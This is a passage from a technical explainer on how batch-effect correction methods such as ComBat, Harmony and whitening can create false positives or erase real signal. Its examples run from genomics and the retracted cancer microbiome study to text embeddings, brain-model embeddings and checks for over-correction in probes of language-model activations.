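4. The calculated standard error is therefore only √(1.8/5) = 0.6 times the true one. A difference that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual cutoff for a 5% test, is really only 1.18 standard errors away.
5. If A and B do not differ at all, chance produces a difference at least that large about 24% of the time, assuming a normal distribution.

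The error is worse at stricter thresholds. Suppose a researcher tests all 768 coordinates of a residual stream and lowers the threshold to 0.05/768 to allow for the number of tests. If no coordinate differs between A and B, the expected number of false positives should be 0.05, but after this kind of correction it is about 13.

Adding samples in the same proportions doesn't help, because the quantities that were 1.8 and 5 grow together. Keeping the batch in the final model avoids the problem. Another option is to account for the correlations that the correction creates between samples. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation and inference* reports that doing this after ComBat lowered the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test from 18.3% to 4.8%.

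### Significant results from random numbers

Nygaard and colleagues took an example from the user guide of the software package that contains ComBat and replaced the gene measurements with random numbers. The test statistics were still too large, as if the groups differed.

They also reanalysed data from a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. Correcting with ComBat while protecting the treatment difference gave 2,011 genes that seemed to respond differently to the two drugs, while including batch in the model instead gave 11. In a dataset from the original ComBat paper, the same change reduced the count from 1,003 to 377. However, those batches were almost balanced, with a ratio of 0.95 compared with 0.36 in the example above, so false positives are probably not the only reason for the drop.

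Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating ComBat*, ran a similar test for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the genome. They generated random data for 48 samples on six chips, with no real differences and no batch effects. They divided the samples into cases and controls and ran ComBat through an analysis package that automatically preserves differences between the two groups. When cases and controls were unevenly spread over the chips, an average of 109,097 of the roughly 758,000 measured sites differed significantly between cases and controls. The average was 5,597 when the arrangement was random and 3,160 when it was balanced.

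The balanced result is surprising because the formula predicts no inflation when the proportions are equal. A likely reason is that each chip held only eight samples. Subtracting estimated effects for six chips and eight rows also removes some of the noise, so a test that still counts 48 independent samples underestimates the noise. The problem shrank in larger balanced studies but grew in unbalanced ones, reaching more than 500,000 significant sites with 768 samples.

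Leaving the case–control difference unprotected in the unbalanced arrangement had the opposite effect, producing no false positives but p-values that were too large. When Zindler and colleagues added real differences to the data, this was the only version of ComBat that made them harder to detect, much as centering shrank the difference from 2 to 0.72.

The simulations also cast doubt on particular findings. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* (Price and Robinson, 2018) describes an unbalanced study of 30 samples in which ComBat produced 9,612 significant sites in one comparison and 19,214 in another. Zindler and colleagues got about 11,300 and 23,500 significant sites from random data with the same layout, more than the real samples produced.

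### The cancer microbiome retraction

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported that different cancers contain different microbes. They searched genetic sequences from 18,116 samples, covering 33 types of cancer, for fragments of bacteria and viruses. They then corrected the counts for batch effects and trained classifiers to recognize each cancer. Most of the classifiers were 95–100% accurate. The paper had 610 citations by June 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024).

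Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two separate problems. First, the original analysis had counted human DNA as bacterial, partly because many published bacterial genomes contain stray human sequences. In 156 bladder samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* was 560,000 in the original data and 36 in the reanalysis.

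The other problem arose during batch correction. A shrimp virus called *Hepandensovirus* had a count of zero in 17,624 of 17,625 samples. After correction, 71 of the 79 samples of one rare cancer had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. The virus had become the most important feature for recognizing that cancer.

To test how much of the accuracy could come from such values, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corrected values and trained a classifier for each of 32 cancers. The typical classifier recognized 94% of tumours of its own type and rejected 90% of the others.

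If a label is linked to the batch, a correction can add information about the label to a column that had none. Suppose all samples of one cancer come from a single sequencing center, and a column has the same value for every sample. If the correction subtracts 0.3 from that center's values and nothing from the others, the column now identifies the center and therefore the cancer. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a 2026 review, notes that some tumor types came from only one center.

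The estimated effect of a center on a constant column should be zero, but methods that pool information across columns can produce a nonzero estimate. In the earlier ComBat example, a coordinate's own offset had a weight of 0.38 for a batch of 10 samples. If the average offset across coordinates is 0.5, ComBat will shift a coordinate with no measured offset by 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31. Poore and colleagues used a different method, and Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that went wrong.

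### Can an empty column be informative?

Most of the original team defended their results in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that they had not given the correction method the cancer type, but this is weak reassurance because the center can serve as a proxy for it.

For their stronger evidence, they trained separate classifiers on the raw and the corrected data from each sequencing center. The two versions were about equally accurate and relied on similar microbes, so correction did not create the signal within a center. But correction could still have created it in the combined data, where differences between centers can help a classifier. The comparison also can't detect errors already in the raw counts.

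Austin and Korem (2025), who had also contributed to the defence, raised a more general objection in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They showed that a transformation can make an empty column informative without using labels. The centered log-ratio, for example, adds a small number to every microbe's share of a sample, takes logarithms, and subtracts the sample's average logarithm. A microbe that is absent everywhere starts with the same logarithm in every sample but ends with a value that depends on the sample's average. If that average differs between sick and healthy people, the empty column predicts illness. In data from 40 pregnancies, a bacterium found in only one sample became associated with premature birth in this way.

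The transformation also reproduced the pattern for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, so Austin and Korem are right that an informative empty column does not prove that labels leaked into the data. Their explanation fits the shrimp virus less well, because a log-ratio would normally give each sample its own value, but 71 samples had exactly the same value. That looks more like an adjustment to a whole group.

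Scaling activations to the same length can make a coordinate differ between groups when it didn't before. Suppose one coordinate is 3 in every activation, and the vectors have length 10 in group A and 15 in group B. Scaling every vector to length 1 changes the coordinate to 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so it now separates the groups perfectly. This separation comes from the original difference in length, but a researcher who looked only at this coordinate would attribute it to the wrong feature.

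*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. The notice does not identify either error as decisive. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin later retracted a study that used the same data, because they could not reproduce its results with an updated method (*Retraction Note*). Some links between microbes and tumours seem to be real. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found many reported links unreliable, but it also describes laboratory experiments in which one species of *Streptococcus* made oral cancer cells grow faster.

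### Correcting randomly labelled batches

In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight methods on data that needed no correction. They took measurements of gene activity in individual cells, randomly assigned half of the cells to each of two batches, and corrected for this meaningless label. They repeated the split 25 times for each dataset. A well-calibrated method should have changed almost nothing.

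They first compared how the cells clustered before and after correction, using a score that is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a dataset of blood cells, ComBat scored 0.93, Harmony 0.92 and Seurat 0.82, and the other five methods scored considerably lower. MNN and two other methods changed the data so much that typically none of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours had been among its 30 nearest before correction.

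Correction also affected tests of individual genes. In the uncorrected blood data, 154 of 2,000 genes differed between two types of immune cell when the test included the batch label. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 did. The problem was smaller when Antonsson and Melsted used the corrected data only to find the clusters and ran the tests on the original measurements.

Harmony was the only method that consistently did well, partly because it reduces its correction where the batches are already well mixed. It did worse with settings that turned this behaviour off. But the study measured only unnecessary changes, so a method that did nothing would have a perfect score. ComBat came close to Harmony on most measures, although earlier comparisons had found newer methods better at removing real batch effects.

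Even simple centering can create a small separation between random halves of one group. In the earlier 1,000-dimension example, errors in the estimated means left the centered groups about 2 apart in new data. With 500 activations in each random half, the same errors would create a gap of about 2 between the halves.

Methods designed to mix batches can also merge categories that are really different. Li and colleagues describe a human lung cell atlas that combined 14 datasets. Two types of immune cell that earlier studies had identified, megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells, became indistinguishable during integration. A quality score averaged over all cells might barely change when a rare type is lost.

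### Removing one direction or whitening everything

The best evidence on how much to remove from network representations comes from text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole sentence or passage. Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the mean embedding for each of 38 models from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. They removed the component along the mean from every embedding, rescaled the result to length 1, and evaluated each model on more than 600 tasks.

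Ren and colleagues counted a model as improved if its average gain was more than two standard errors above zero. On classification tasks, 29 models improved, 9 showed no clear change and none got worse. On retrieval tasks, which involve searching for relevant texts, 22 improved and 4 got worse. Models with longer mean vectors tended to benefit more on classification. The researchers noticed this pattern early and deliberately added models with long means, so the absence of classification losses may not extend to embedding models in general.

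They then compared milder and stronger corrections on five models. The table gives the change in average score in percentage points. All the embeddings have length 1, so a mean of length 0.85 is very large.

| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Top three components removed | Random direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.58 | 0.00 | −5.18 |
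| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.78 | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.14 | −0.01 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.64 |

Removing one direction helped a little when the mean vector was long, but whitening hurt every model, probably because it also enlarges directions that contain little except noise. The experiment tried only one untuned version of whitening, and in the study by Ono and colleagues, whitening improved agreement with human similarity ratings for the most anisotropic models. Whitening is still a poor default for embeddings that will be used for many purposes.

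The reason for the small gains is less clear. A linear classifier with an intercept can absorb any shift in the embeddings, so subtracting a mean should not help it. Indeed, subtracting the mean without rescaling changed average scores by only −0.14 to +0.07 points.

The benefit may therefore come from the rescaling. If the mean has length 0.85, the rest of a typical embedding has length √(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.53, and rescaling nearly doubles it. A classifier that penalizes large weights can then use differences between texts more easily. Rescaling would also explain why models with longer means benefited more. Removing a random direction does not control for this effect, because it hardly changes the lengths. Multiplying the original embeddings by 1.9 would be a better control.

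### What ComBat leaves behind in brain-scan models

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two networks that turn recordings of brain activity into vectors. Their scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) came from nine batches, collected at several hospitals and universities. They trained classifiers on the vectors, before and after applying ComBat, to predict either the batch (which they call the site) or the diagnosis. The table gives the accuracies.

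| Model and classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.5% | 25.4% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

After ComBat, the nonlinear classifiers could still identify the site more than half the time, although the linear classifiers' results alone would suggest that most of the site information was gone. We would expect this because ComBat adjusts each coordinate separately and can leave differences between sites in how the coordinates vary together.

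After ComBat, the linear classifier's accuracy in predicting diagnosis from SwiFT fell by about ten points. Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected, which is true for BrainLM. ComBat may have removed real information about ADHD from SwiFT. Alternatively, the classifier may have been using the site as a clue to the diagnosis, in which case the lower figure better reflects how well it detects ADHD. That clue can be strong, since in another of their experiments accuracy on SwiFT was 100% when one site supplied only patients and another only healthy people, compared with 72–77% within either site.

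Measuring accuracy within each site, before and after correction, would help distinguish the two explanations. Differences between sites can't help a classifier within a single site, so a drop there would point to a loss of real information.

### Checks for over-correction

A basic check is to choose some structure that the correction must preserve and measure it before and after. With activations, this could be the difference between two languages or between prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Correction can preserve broad differences while removing rare or subtle ones, as in the lung atlas, so the structure used for the check should be about as subtle as the structure under study.

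A difference planted to test a correction should have the same imbalance between groups as the property being studied, because a balanced test can miss damage to an unbalanced property. Suppose a researcher plants the difference by adding a fixed vector to some of the activations. Centering each group leaves the difference intact if half of each group receives the vector, but shrinks it to 36% of its original size if 90% of one group and 10% of the other receive it.

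Results should also hold in a group that was not used to fit the classifier. Treis and colleagues found that Harmony raised scores for batch mixing by 0.19–0.24 in their cell images and changed scores for biological structure by less than 0.01. But for one corrected model and dataset, blacking out the background preserved 94% of the performance at matching repeated experiments within the study, and only 32% when the test images came from a new batch. The equivalent test for a probe would use a prompt source absent from its training data.

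Shuffling labels can reveal false positives, but only if the researcher shuffles them before the correction and then repeats the whole analysis. Shuffling afterwards would break any link that the correction had created. The shuffle also has to preserve the layout. In the example with nine As and one B, shuffling across both batches would usually make the design more balanced and hide the problem. Shuffling within each batch keeps the nine-to-one proportions, so the excess of false positives would appear. Replacing the data with random numbers in the original layout, as Nygaard and Zindler did, works in the same way.

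The remaining check is to correct data that have no batch effect. A researcher can divide prompts from a single source into two artificial groups, keeping each passage whole, and see whether correction changes distances, nearest neighbours or the accuracy of a probe. A random division tests for unnecessary changes, but it gives both groups nearly the same mix of languages, so it can't reveal the shrinkage from 2 to 0.72. To test for that, the researcher can put 90% of the English prompts and 10% of the French ones in one group and the rest in the other. All the prompts still come from one source, so the correction must have caused any loss of the difference between English and French.
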